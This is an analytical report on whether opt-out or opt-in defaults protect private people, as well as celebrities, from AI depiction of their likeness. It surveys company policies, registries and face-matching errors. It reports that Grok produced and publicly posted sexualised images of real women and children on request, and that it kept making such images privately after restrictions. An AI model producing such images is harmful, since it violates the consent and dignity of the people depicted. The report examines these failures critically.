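# Opt-out versus opt-in defaults for protecting people from generative AI depiction

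## Depiction, defaults and how to tell whom a scheme protects

Generative AI systems make images, video and speech on request, and some of these outputs depict real people. A depiction here is an output that shows or imitates an identifiable real person, and a person's likeness is the face, voice and other features by which others recognise them. Whoever runs or regulates such a system needs a default, which is the rule for people who have neither agreed nor objected to being depicted. An opt-out rule allows depiction until the person objects, and an opt-in rule forbids it until the person agrees. The two rules have much the same effect for someone who knows about the choice, can make it without effort or expense, and can count on others to obey it, but the choice between them matters for everyone else.

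Under either rule, a film actor and a schoolteacher are exposed to depiction in different ways. Anyone can type the actor's name into an image generator and get a recognisable face. If they type the teacher's name, they will most likely get a stranger's face. To depict the teacher, they have to supply a photograph, perhaps one from the school's website.

### Two routes to a depiction

An image model can depict the actor because in training it sees huge numbers of captioned pictures and comes to associate some names with some faces. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the image generator it had just built into ChatGPT, acknowledged that the model could in many instances depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. The benchmark *NAMESAKES* (2026) tests this across degrees of fame, using the names and faces of over a thousand public figures from Wikipedia,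 with page views as a measure of fame and a set of altered names for comparison. Image models often reproduced celebrities accurately. Given a name they did not recognise, they often generated a plausible face from demographic cues. Everyone in the dataset is a public figure of some sort, so the teacher is less well known than any of them, but nothing in the results suggests that models would depict her any more or less accurately than the least known people in it.

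In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training photographs of a person an image model needs before it can imitate their face. They studied early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data anyone could inspect. For each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they generated a thousand pictures, scored the faces against the training photographs, and looked for the point at which resemblance jumped as the number of photographs rose. In the older versions it jumped at 234 photographs for politicians and 364 for celebrities; in a later one, at 369 and 527. These counts are a rough guide even for the models tested. One woman appeared in 706 training pictures but alone in only six, and the model imitated her badly. Verma and colleagues do not claim that the figures hold for other models, and nobody should read them as a safe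 limit today. The figures do show why it has been hard to generate a likeness of someone by name when they have only a few dozen pictures online.

The teacher's route avoids all this, because the user supplies the likeness. The programmer Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, gave ChatGPT a photograph of himself, asked it to add a bear, and thought the result was very clearly him. The model did not need to know who he was. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, describe the same method in newer models such as GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, which work from one or more reference photographs with no extra training. They also found that the likeness drifts when a user edits a picture repeatedly, or when the person is small in the frame or appears with others. They work for a company that sells a remedy for this drift, so they have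 some interest in finding it large. In any case, a teacher could not rely on the drift for protection.

A more laborious version of the teacher's route is to fine-tune a downloadable model on pictures of one person. This takes as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The paper reports almost 35,000 such models publicly available, nearly all on a site called Civitai. Together, the models had been downloaded almost 15 million times. One person targeted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

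The distinction between the routes may be starting to weaken. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a mode that uses live web search results to make an image. OpenAI does not specify there whether the search fetches photographs of named people. If a system does that, the teacher with a staff portrait on a school website is in nearly the same position as the actor, because nobody has to upload anything.

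### Training, generation and circulation

A person might refuse to let others use their pictures in training, generate a depiction of them, or circulate a finished depiction. People often treat these refusals as one, and so do some protection schemes, but refusing one use does little to prevent the others.

Refusing training could help the actor if developers removed enough photographs before training. It does very little for the teacher, whose photograph the user uploads with the request. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) similarly argue in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that cleaner training data for the underlying models has limited effect on the models that users fine-tune on their own small sets of pictures, most of which are never disclosed. About 15 per cent of the add-on models they found on Civitai imitated particular real people.

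A person's refusal to be depicted in generated images has to take effect when someone requests an image. A system could apply it through checks like those described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which cover the text of a request, any uploaded picture and the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI presents these checks as a way to enforce its own content policies. A system that also enforced individuals' wishes would need to know whose wishes applied.

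Refusing circulation means acting on a depiction that already exists, usually through notice and takedown, in which a platform removes material after a complaint. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. The proposed law would protect everyone, famous or not, but would impose liability for distributing a replica, not for creation alone. Under such a law, the teacher could take legal action against a pupil who posted a fake of her, but not against one who made a fake and kept it private.

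Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, illustrates the gap between generating an image and circulating it. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it immediately posted the results in public. X later barred requests to Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. But Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

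Generation is the main subject here. Training and circulation matter where a scheme ties them to generation, or where the law covers only them.

### The steps of an opt-out

Many schemes rely on a registry, a list where people record a refusal or a permission for others to consult. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness* that the actor's non-profit, RSL Media, opened one to people in the United States and the European Union in June 2026. The organisation is now called the Human Consent Foundation, and its page *Protect Human Creativity* explains that people can allow a use, allow it with terms, or prohibit it. On the same page, Nikki Hexum argues that this decision "should not be reserved for only those who can afford lawyers". A registry can work with either default, recording refusals under an opt-out rule or permissions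 under an opt-in rule.

An entry on a list prevents nothing by itself. Under an opt-out rule the person must first hear of the scheme, then be eligible and able to apply, then enrol. After that a system has to recognise that a request concerns them, and its operator has to honour the refusal. A group's coverage, the share of its members whose unwanted depictions the scheme actually prevents, is the product of these steps:

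C = a × e × r × m × h

| Factor | Meaning | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share of the group aware of the scheme | A survey |
| e | Of those aware, the share eligible and able to apply | The scheme's terms, and trials of its application form |
| r | Of those eligible and able, the share who enrol | The registry's records |
| m | For an enrolled person, the chance that a system recognises them | Test requests |
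| h | After recognition, the chance that the operator honours the refusal | Test requests and audits |

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the product does not require the steps to be independent. They surely are not, since people who hear of a scheme through an agent are also more likely to get help with the form. If a registry holds 5 per cent of a group, that figure is already a × e × r, and multiplying it by awareness again would count awareness twice.

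Every factor can fail on its own. After news in March 2025 that OpenAI kept an opt-out list for ChatGPT's images, BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025) asked where the list was and how to get on it, which is a problem of awareness. A teacher in Brazil may know about the Human Consent Registry but live outside the two territories it covers. Recognition depends on what the user submits, because a system can compare a typed name with a list of names, but an uploaded photograph may come without a name. Clubic's *Cate Blanchett lance à Bruxelles un registre* (2026) points out that no company has to consult the registry, so a refusal may not be honoured. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there is no operator to refuse the request. For all the tools people use, h is an average weighted by the share of attempts made with each tool.

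Because the factors multiply, a zero anywhere brings coverage to zero. A famous registry with universal enrolment protects nobody if no image generator consults it. Multiplication also compounds small differences between groups. If famous people enjoy a modest advantage of one and a half times at each of the five steps, their coverage ends up more than seven times as high. (That is arithmetic, not an estimate; a fuller calculation belongs with the comparison of opt-in rules.)

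Public health has used a chain like this for decades. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* describes the version that Tanahashi proposed in 1978. It starts with the people for whom a service is available, then narrows to those who can use it, those who are willing to use it, those who do use it, and finally those who receive effective care. A clinic can be available to many people but treat few of them effectively. Similarly, an opt-out form can be open to everyone but protect few people if no one is obliged to read the responses.

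### A claim that could turn out false

Critics of opt-out schemes hold that they mostly protect people who are already powerful or well advised. This claim can be tested by measuring whether coverage is much higher for people who are famous, wealthy or represented by an agent, lawyer or union than for private persons (people without fame, an agent or a public role). "Much higher" has no natural cut-off, but it should mean a multiple rather than a few percentage points.

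The claim is about rates of coverage, so a head count can mislead. Private people vastly outnumber film actors, so nine in ten names on a registry might belong to unknown people even if actors were far better covered. Likewise, a newspaper list of celebrities who have signed up is not evidence for the claim unless we also know how many teachers have. Ratios can also mislead. If a scheme covers 2 per cent of actors and 0.2 per cent of teachers, the rate for actors is ten times higher, but the scheme protects hardly anyone, and "it protects the powerful" would be a poor description of it.

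The plainest evidence against the claim would be similar enrolment rates among private and prominent people who know of the scheme and can apply. The claim could also fail at the later steps. If operators ignore everyone's refusals alike, an actor's advantage in awareness and paperwork makes no difference. Fame may even be a disadvantage at those steps. OpenAI defended depictions of public figures partly for their value to satire and political speech, and a scheme that made exceptions on such grounds would lower h for a senator but not for a teacher. Finally, if a registry served unpaid campaigners and minor performers as well as it served stars, that would suggest that motivation or organisation drives coverage more than power does.

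### Unequal access and unequal need

A gap in coverage can arise because private persons cannot get protection or because fewer of them need it. Only the first cause supports the complaint against opt-outs. Health researchers separate the two by counting only people who need a service. In *Assessing Barriers to Effective Coverage of Health Services for Adolescents*, effective coverage is the proportion of those people who receive care good enough to achieve the desired effect. The equivalent here is to calculate C only among people whom someone tries to depict against their wishes.

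*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified 16,876 requests on one 4chan board for AI "nudification", the faking of nude pictures of real people, and 74.75 per cent of them targeted non-celebrities. Requests for celebrities succeeded slightly more often, at about 25 per cent against 22, but more than twice as many requests for non-celebrities were fulfilled. On Civitai, Hawkins and colleagues examined the hundred most downloaded models of real people tagged "Celebrity" and found that 46 imitated women in film and television and another 25 imitated musicians. The 4chan figure is probably the better guide to abuse among acquaintances, because the Civitai sample was limited to that tag and a public model of an unknown teacher has few potential downloaders. However, the 4chan figure describes a single board whose users went there for that kind of abuse.

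The chatbot Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, by the New York Times's conservative estimate. Conger and colleagues found both well-known performers and apparently everyday users among the targets, but the proportions remain unclear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about three million sexualised images, but this figure does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures made from text alone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

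The need for protection differs by sex at least as much as by fame. Of the models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues examined in detail, 96 per cent targeted women. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 paid requests on Civitai for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Anyone who compares famous people with private ones without accounting for sex could easily mistake a difference between the sexes for an effect of fame.

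Celebrities are a tiny part of the population but drew a quarter of the requests on the 4chan board, so an actor runs a much greater risk than a teacher, even though most victims are private individuals like the teacher. Higher enrolment among actors might therefore just be a sensible response to that risk. A fairer way to judge a scheme is to compare the actor with a teacher who has just learned that a pupil is making fakes of her, and ask which of them it would protect.

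## How AI companies decide who may be depicted

Until March 2025, OpenAI tried to stop its image generators from depicting any public figure. It then dropped the block for adult public figures, let them opt out instead, and changed course several more times as actors, agents and bereaved families complained. These disputes can show whether famous people can push a company into changing its default, and whether private individuals, such as a teacher, benefit when they do.

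### The opt-out list of March 2025

OpenAI's earlier DALL·E generators had technical safeguards meant to block all images of public figures. According to the safety document for ChatGPT's new generator, which Willison quotes, the company dropped these safeguards for adults but still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18. Requests to depict adult public figures now had to pass only the checks that already applied to edits of uploaded photographs, such as those for violence, hateful imagery and erotic content. Public figures who objected could opt out.

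In the personal blog post *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, explained the choice of an opt-out list over a block on public figures. A block would require someone to decide who counts as a public figure, and Jang did not want staff to judge who is "important enough". An opt-out list would let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" decide for themselves. Jang also argued that companies easily imagine harms but tend to overlook the value of images that a cautious rule prevents.

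This is a fair objection to a block that depends on fame, but an opt-out list does not solve the problem. OpenAI's safety document offered the opt-out only to public figures, so someone still had to decide whether an applicant was famous enough to opt out. Jang's wording was broader. Anyone can be depicted from an uploaded photograph, and one reader asked under the post about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Requiring everyone's consent would also have spared staff from judging how famous people are, though it would have ruled out much of the satire that OpenAI wanted to allow.

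Competition is a likelier cause of this change than demand from celebrities, who had little reason to want it because it took a protection away from them. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* noted that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, placed almost no restrictions on images at the time.

The list was hard to find at first, as BGR had complained. In April, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that politicians had apparently either decided against opting out or did not know they could. By 22 July at the latest there was a form, and OpenAI directed public figures to it in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025). On the same page, OpenAI told users not to edit a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. The written rules therefore protected the teacher more strongly than the actor, who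 had to object, because anyone who uploaded the teacher's photograph needed her permission first. But OpenAI described no step requiring users to prove that she had given it.

People now make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). OpenAI has not published how many opt-out requests it has received or accepted, so outsiders can't work out what share of actors or teachers enrolled in the opt-out.

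### Sora 2 and the talent agencies

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the release of a video and audio generator and a social app, Sora, on 30 September 2025. The app had different defaults for different subjects. According to OpenAI, living people could appear only if they had recorded themselves for a feature called cameos. Dead public figures could appear without anyone's agreement. Copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners objected. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* noted that OpenAI had itself criticised opt-out proposals for AI training because of their "significant implementation challenges".

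Hollywood agents gave a different account of the rule for living actors. Before the launch, OpenAI indicated that actors would be included unless they opted out, according to people who spoke to The Spokesman-Review. OpenAI disputes this and says it always intended to give public figures control. Agencies also complained that the company had told some rights holders they would have to opt out and others that they would not, according to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*, which cites the Hollywood Reporter.

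Opting out was apparently laborious too. Sherwood News reported that each client would have to opt out individually, and that OpenAI had no streamlined process or dedicated staff for the requests. Sources in The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* said there was no formal mechanism, only a link for removing items one by one, which an agency executive called slow and cumbersome. The agents had an interest in making OpenAI look bad, because some also wanted payment for their clients, and part of their complaint concerned films and characters rather than faces. Still, their accounts of the procedure are consistent, and OpenAI's reply addressed its intentions rather than the procedure.

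WME, whose clients include Michael B. Jordan and Oprah Winfrey, sent OpenAI one notice on behalf of everyone it represents. Its chief digital officer told the firm's agents that artists should have a choice in how others use their likeness, according to Music Business Worldwide. WME's actors did not have to know about Sora or find and fill in a form, whereas people without agents, such as teachers, have no one to do this for them. The notice may not have worked, however, because OpenAI reportedly insisted on individual requests.

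On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made the fastest concession of the autumn. He promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule that he said already applied to likeness.

### Dr King and the recently deceased

Sora's users soon made videos of dead celebrities. PC Gamer described one in which Martin Luther King Jr. made monkey noises during his "I have a dream" speech. Other videos showed him stealing from a grocery store, and Biometric Update listed Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X among the other subjects. The daughters of King and the actor Robin Williams objected publicly. Zelda Williams called the clips "a waste of time and energy" on Instagram, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*.

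Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) reported that OpenAI had paused depictions of King by 17 October, 17 days after the launch, after complaints from his estate. The estate must have complained after the launch, so OpenAI took less than 17 days to respond.

The company also announced a general rule that public figures and their families should control the use of their likeness, and that an estate or authorised representative could ask for a block. Fortune (2025) found it unclear how OpenAI would tell a public figure from a historical one, or whether each family would have to apply separately. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* reported that a spokeswoman then narrowed the offer to "recently deceased" public figures, and found that videos of the painter Bob Ross and of Michael Jackson were still on the app. Recency cannot explain why King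 got a block and they did not, because he died in 1968, long before either of them. King's estate had asked for a block, and TheWrap's writer observed that the estate had resources and represented an extremely well-known man.

Fame alone was not enough, however. Zelda Williams's protest received wide coverage, but OpenAI announced no comparable block for her father, the film star Robin Williams.

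The rule has critics on both sides. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, argues that OpenAI's approach leaves individuals and estates to scour the internet for misuse. It describes the King episode as part of a habit of releasing tools first and dealing with ethical concerns later. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* is sympathetic to the King family but raises concerns about who else will make such requests. It says a president with power over AI companies could press them to block depictions that mock him, and some generators might end up refusing to show real people at all.

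Both the original statement and the narrower version included no provision for the family of a private person. If a pupil had animated a teacher who had died, the teacher's relatives would have had to report the video like any other user.

### Bryan Cranston's complaint

The actor Bryan Cranston found that people could generate his face and voice in Sora 2 without his consent, and he went to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and his agents. On 20 October, 20 days after the launch, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. In the statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations, and said that its policy had required opt-in from the start and that it had strengthened its guardrails.

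The dispute was therefore about compliance. If OpenAI's account is right, the default already required Cranston's consent and the system failed to apply it. An opt-in rule can fail just as an opt-out list can, because both require software to detect that a request concerns someone who has not agreed.

TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that the union's president, Sean Astin, welcomed a protocol under which "all artists" could choose whether to take part. The policy was broader, covering "all artists, performers, and individuals" according to MPR News (2025), so the teacher had the same right as Cranston without having to ask.

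The teacher probably gained less from the fix than Cranston did. Better filters for well-known names and faces would help him, but someone faking the teacher would start from a photograph. Her protection depended on how well the app stopped people from uploading pictures of others, which Cranston had not complained about.

### OpenAI's rule in late 2026

These arrangements did not last long. On 23 March 2026, OpenAI published an overview of Sora's safeguards, including its likeness controls (summarised in Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*). The next day, AP (2026) reported that the company was shutting the app down. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the closing date of the version for outside developers. OpenAI attributed the decision to demand for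 computing power and a shift towards robotics research, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) reported that the company also abandoned plans to add video generation to ChatGPT.

Sora may return under another owner. In October 2026 the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to hand it to a start-up co-founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, which would sell it as a tool for professional film-makers. According to a summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora*, the two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself. If the transfer went ahead, any refusal that an estate or agency had lodged with OpenAI would have to be registered with the new owner.

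OpenAI's current rules for still images are in two documents that do not quite match. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid using the models' image and video inputs to reproduce a person's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights". Read literally, this covers the teacher's uploaded photograph but not the actor's typed name. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover both, but forbid using a likeness without consent only "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obvious cartoon of a senator made from a text prompt therefore seems to need no permission, while a convincing fake photograph of the senator or the teacher does.

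OpenAI's written default for realistic fakes is now opt-in for everyone. Celebrity pressure does not seem to have caused this, because a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025, before the King and Cranston statements, already included a clause on likeness. The latest revision did not address likeness, judging by OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

The written rule binds users, and the software enforces only part of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the document for its successor, Images 2.5, describe filters against political, sexual and otherwise sensitive deepfakes, but no check on whether the person depicted has agreed. Neither these documents nor the two sets of terms mention the 2025 opt-out list, so it is unclear whether an entry on it still has any effect. In the forum post *Feature Request*, an artist, tong-118, asked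 OpenAI to exempt fine art from its limits on images of public figures. This single post is weak evidence that ChatGPT refuses some requests for such images.

The filters may do more for the teacher than the list could. A filter that blocks every attempt to undress someone works without identifying her, and she does not need to have heard of it. It would not stop a pupil from making a fully clothed fake of her shoplifting, though that would break the rule on consent. In a test with prompts written to provoke forbidden images, OpenAI found that the main version of Images 2.5 let through a violating picture for 0.52 per cent of the sexual prompts. The figure was 1.64 per cent for a mixed category that includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", religious satire and attempts to evade the safeguards. OpenAI did not report a separate figure for real people, or for pictures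 that were harmless in content but made without consent.

### Grok and the undressing of ordinary people

xAI already had a written rule against pornographic depictions of real people when users of X began asking Grok to undress women in late December 2025. The rule made little difference. Over the nine days that the New York Times studied, its estimate works out at 200,000 sexualised images of women a day or more.

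The company first responded on 9 January 2026 by allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. That reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but did not forbid any of the pictures themselves. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed a day later. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. On 14 January California's attorney general announced another. The same day, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

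This restriction covered all real people without requiring them to enrol. It came between two and three weeks after the surge began, about as long as OpenAI took to respond in the cases of King and Cranston, but by then Grok had posted far more pictures. It applied to only one kind of image on one public account and did not stop people from making such images in private.

### The rules at other companies

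Other developers also tend to forbid certain uses of a likeness rather than keep a list of people who have refused to be depicted. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars users from deceptively impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosing it. Meta said in August 2025 that it allowed AI images of public figures but not nude or sexually suggestive ones. Such rules allow a harmless, clearly labelled fake of an actor even if the actor objects.

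Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used that freedom in November 2026 when he promoted Meta's AI agent with an AI-generated Instagram video of Altman in a furry hooded suit and face paint (gen-ai.news, *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram*, 2026). The site thought the video lacked a clear notice that it was synthetic. If Altman had not agreed to it, even the head of a leading AI company could not count on a competitor to ask first.

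ByteDance and Midjourney have at times used outright blocks. In February 2026, within days of releasing its video model Seedance 2.0, ByteDance stopped accepting pictures of real people as references. It did so after a well-known Chinese video-maker showed that the model could reproduce his voice from a photograph of his face. The block covered ordinary people as well as celebrities. Midjourney, by contrast, blocked requests for two of the most powerful people in the world, Joe Biden and Donald Trump, before the 2024 US election. Its aim was to keep fakes out of the campaign.

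Google has gone further in protecting people after a video is posted. YouTube, which it owns, has accepted privacy complaints about AI-generated likenesses since 2023, and anyone who appears in such a video can file one. YouTube has also built a tool that scans the site for unauthorised images of a person and flags them to that person's account. It first offered the tool to clients of Creative Artists Agency, one of the two agencies in the Cranston statement, and then to top creators such as MrBeast. When TheWrap reported on the tool in autumn 2025, members of YouTube's partner programme were next, and all creators were due to have it in January 2026. The tool still required an account, so it did not help someone, such as a teacher, who had never posted a video.

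### Did pressure from famous people change the rules?

Times in the table run from the launch or surge that prompted the complaint, because the date of the complaint itself is mostly unknown.

| Change | Who pressed for it, and how | Time | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its block on adult public figures, March 2025 | No known complainant; a competitor was more permissive | Not applicable | Adult public figures, who lost a protection and got an opt-out |
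| OpenAI promises more control over characters, 3 October 2025 | Studios and talent agencies, directly | 3 days | Owners of characters |
| OpenAI blocks King, by 17 October 2025 | King's estate, directly | At most 17 days | King, then estates of recently deceased public figures |
| OpenAI strengthens Sora's guardrails, 20 October 2025 | Cranston, through his union and agents | 20 days | Everyone on paper; probably well-known people most |
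| X restricts Grok's account, 14 January 2026 | Governments and regulators, amid a public outcry | 2 to 3 weeks | All real people, for one kind of image |

The three changes of October 2025 fit the idea that pressure from famous people works. Each followed a complaint from someone backed by an agency, a union or an estate, and OpenAI named the King estate's complaints as its reason for acting. Having an organisation's backing seems to have mattered at least as much as being famous. Cranston and King's heirs had institutions that could negotiate with OpenAI, whereas Zelda Williams objected on Instagram.

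The other two changes do not fit this pattern. In March 2025 OpenAI removed a protection for famous people, and in January 2026 X gave in to governments over images whose targets included many apparently ordinary users. Five episodes are also a poor sample. They are known because they made the news, and a private person's complaint rarely does, even when the company acts on it.

Private individuals gained something from these changes, but less than the public attention would suggest. The estate rule did not help them. The Cranston statement confirmed a right they already formally had and fixed a fault that mostly affected people the model could recognise. The restriction on Grok helped them most directly and protected them regardless of who they were.

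Many other abuses fall outside all these rules. *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails*, from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's 2025 records of harm from generative AI, covers both the King block and the case of a woman who received AI-generated pictures of herself hanging from a noose and screaming while on fire. These pictures violate most companies' rules on threats and harassment, so she did not need a new right. But someone made them anyway, and she could only report them after seeing them.

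## How a system recognises someone who has opted out

Suppose a teacher learns that a pupil is making fakes of her, and she opts out through a registry that the pupil's image generator consults. The registry has to verify her identity and store something that identifies her. The generator then has to compare that record with the typed request, the uploaded picture or the finished image. Whether any of these checks works depends mostly on what the registry stored.

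### From the form to the finished picture

A registry needs proof of identity because people could otherwise file in each other's names. An impostor who opted a senator out might block harmless satire. It would be worse if an impostor registered a teacher's consent, since every generator could then let anyone depict her.

YouTube requires strong proof of identity for its likeness detection tool, which looks for AI fakes of a person's face. YouTube says applicants submit a government-issued ID and a short video of their face, and that verification can take up to five days. The Human Consent Registry also verifies identity. Dellinger describes a form that takes biographical details, such as name and profession, and identity markers, such as a website or social media account. A teacher who has kept off the internet has fewer of these than an actor, though that may not prevent her from registering.

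When someone chooses "prohibited", the registry turns that choice into a machine-readable signal attached to a Human Consent ID. It also keeps a timestamped record, which could later help a regulator or a court, according to Newman (2026) in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*.

Now suppose the pupil uploads the teacher's portrait from the school website and asks the generator to put "this woman" in handcuffs. If the opt-out record contains only the teacher's name, the pupil gets the fake, because the prompt doesn't include her name and the checks on the uploaded and finished images have no record of her face to compare against. If the record includes a template of her face, the generator can stop the request at the upload or, failing that, at the output. If the record is a hash of the staff portrait, the generator can stop this request but not one that starts from a different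 photograph of her.

### What a name, a template and a hash can catch

A name is the easiest record to store and check. It suits an actor whom users depict by name, but blocking it affects everyone who shares it. The American film actor Chris Evans shares his name with a well-known British broadcaster, so a block would apply to both, even if only one had opted out. Details such as a profession or a website help a registry tell namesakes apart, but users seldom put them in a request. A name is nearly useless for protecting the teacher, whose pupil uploads a photograph.

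A template is a set of numbers that software computes from a face or a voice, so that two pictures or recordings of the same person give similar numbers. The software compares two templates and reports a match when the difference between them is below a threshold. This works even if an upload has no name attached. It can also work on a finished image, but a generated face is an imitation, and the software may fail to match it even when the teacher's colleagues would recognise it.

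To join the registry, a person has to hand over biometric data, which she can't change after a leak as she could a password. If many companies consult the registry, somebody also has to decide where to compare her biometric template with users' pictures. Either the registry sends her template to every company, which creates more places it could leak from, or the companies send their users' pictures to the registry, which reduces those users' privacy.

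A hash is a short code computed from one file. The kind that platforms use for pictures stays the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or recompresses the file, and nobody can reconstruct the picture from it in any useful detail. It involves much less personal data than a template and rarely confuses one person with another, because it does not represent a person at all. For the same reason it can't recognise a new depiction of someone. Hashes therefore do most of their work in circulation, where the problem is that the same file keeps coming back. (The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some platforms use such fingerprints to keep removed replicas from returning.)

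So the easiest record to collect protects the actor on the route that exposes him most, but the teacher needs the most intrusive record.

### False matches on a long list

Face matching also gets harder as the opt-out list gets longer. In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 uploaded photographs with one face in each, 100 show someone who has opted out. The software recognises 95 of these, but it also wrongly reports a match once in every million comparisons between a face and a stranger's template.

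That error rate sounds negligible, but the software has to compare each upload with every template on the list. If a million people have enrolled, the chance of at least one false match for a person who is not on the list is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

and the software would refuse most of the harmless photographs.

| Templates on the list | False matches per comparison | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong |
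|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 95 | about 100 | about half |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 95 | about 63,000 | over 99 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 95 | about 100 | about half |

These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the comparisons are independent. In reality they are not, because some people have siblings on the list and others have unusually common features. But the pattern holds for any realistic numbers. When few uploads show an enrolled person, even a tiny error rate produces many wrong refusals. The operator can raise the threshold to require a closer resemblance, but the software then misses more of the people who enrolled.

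The table implies that a list of a thousand film stars is far easier to enforce than a list of a million members of the public. To keep wrong refusals at the same level, software for the longer list needs an error rate a thousand times lower. A company that wanted to limit complaints from its users would therefore have a reason to check only for famous faces, and its system would then fail to recognise ordinary people who had opted out in the same way.

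Face recognition makes more errors for some groups than for others. In a 2019 study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms for demographic differences. The rate of false matches often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. On application photographs, rates were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, although some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false matches than men. Rates of missed matches varied much less, often by a factor of less than three.

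Software has improved since 2019, and even then NIST found some algorithms for searching long lists with no detectable gap in false matches. The ratios show what can happen when an algorithm is chosen carelessly, and they come from photographs of real faces, not generated ones. Still, the effect on a registry could be large. In the last row of the table, the software refuses about one harmless upload in a thousand. For a group with ten times the rate of false matches, and as many similar faces on the list, it would refuse about one in a hundred. The people refused would mostly be trying to edit their own pictures, and would never have asked for the registry.

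### The Human Consent Registry

The Human Consent Registry has been open since June 2026 and is free for people who register themselves. Those with an agent, guild or manager can register through an approved pathway, according to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026). People who choose "allowed with terms" can, for example, ask for payment, according to Euronews (2026).

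An entry covers a person's name, image, likeness, voice and movement, but that doesn't mean a system can use it to recognise them. Neither the launch announcement nor Dellinger's description of the form mentions a face or voice template that a generator could compare with an upload. As described, the registry offers a name, some biographical details and perhaps a link to photographs. A developer could compute a template from any linked photographs, but would have to build that system itself and decide whether it was allowed to.

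Accounts also differ on which uses a refusal is meant to stop. Dellinger writes that AI systems can check the ID before including someone's likeness in training data. Heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*, which appeared before the registry opened, mentions training, generation and imitation. A refusal would help the teacher only if it stopped generation.

In October 2026, the Human Consent Foundation's website listed no AI developers among its supporters. The list consisted of Creative Artists Agency (CAA), the Music Artists Coalition, and film people such as Meryl Streep, Tom Hanks and Viola Davis. The closest thing to an industry endorsement at the launch came from Scott Mann, co-chief executive of Flawless, which makes AI tools for film production. Mann praised the registry but did not promise that Flawless would consult it. According to the launch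 announcement, AI systems "will be able to check" the registry. The foundation now says they do check it before using protected rights, but does not name any system that does.

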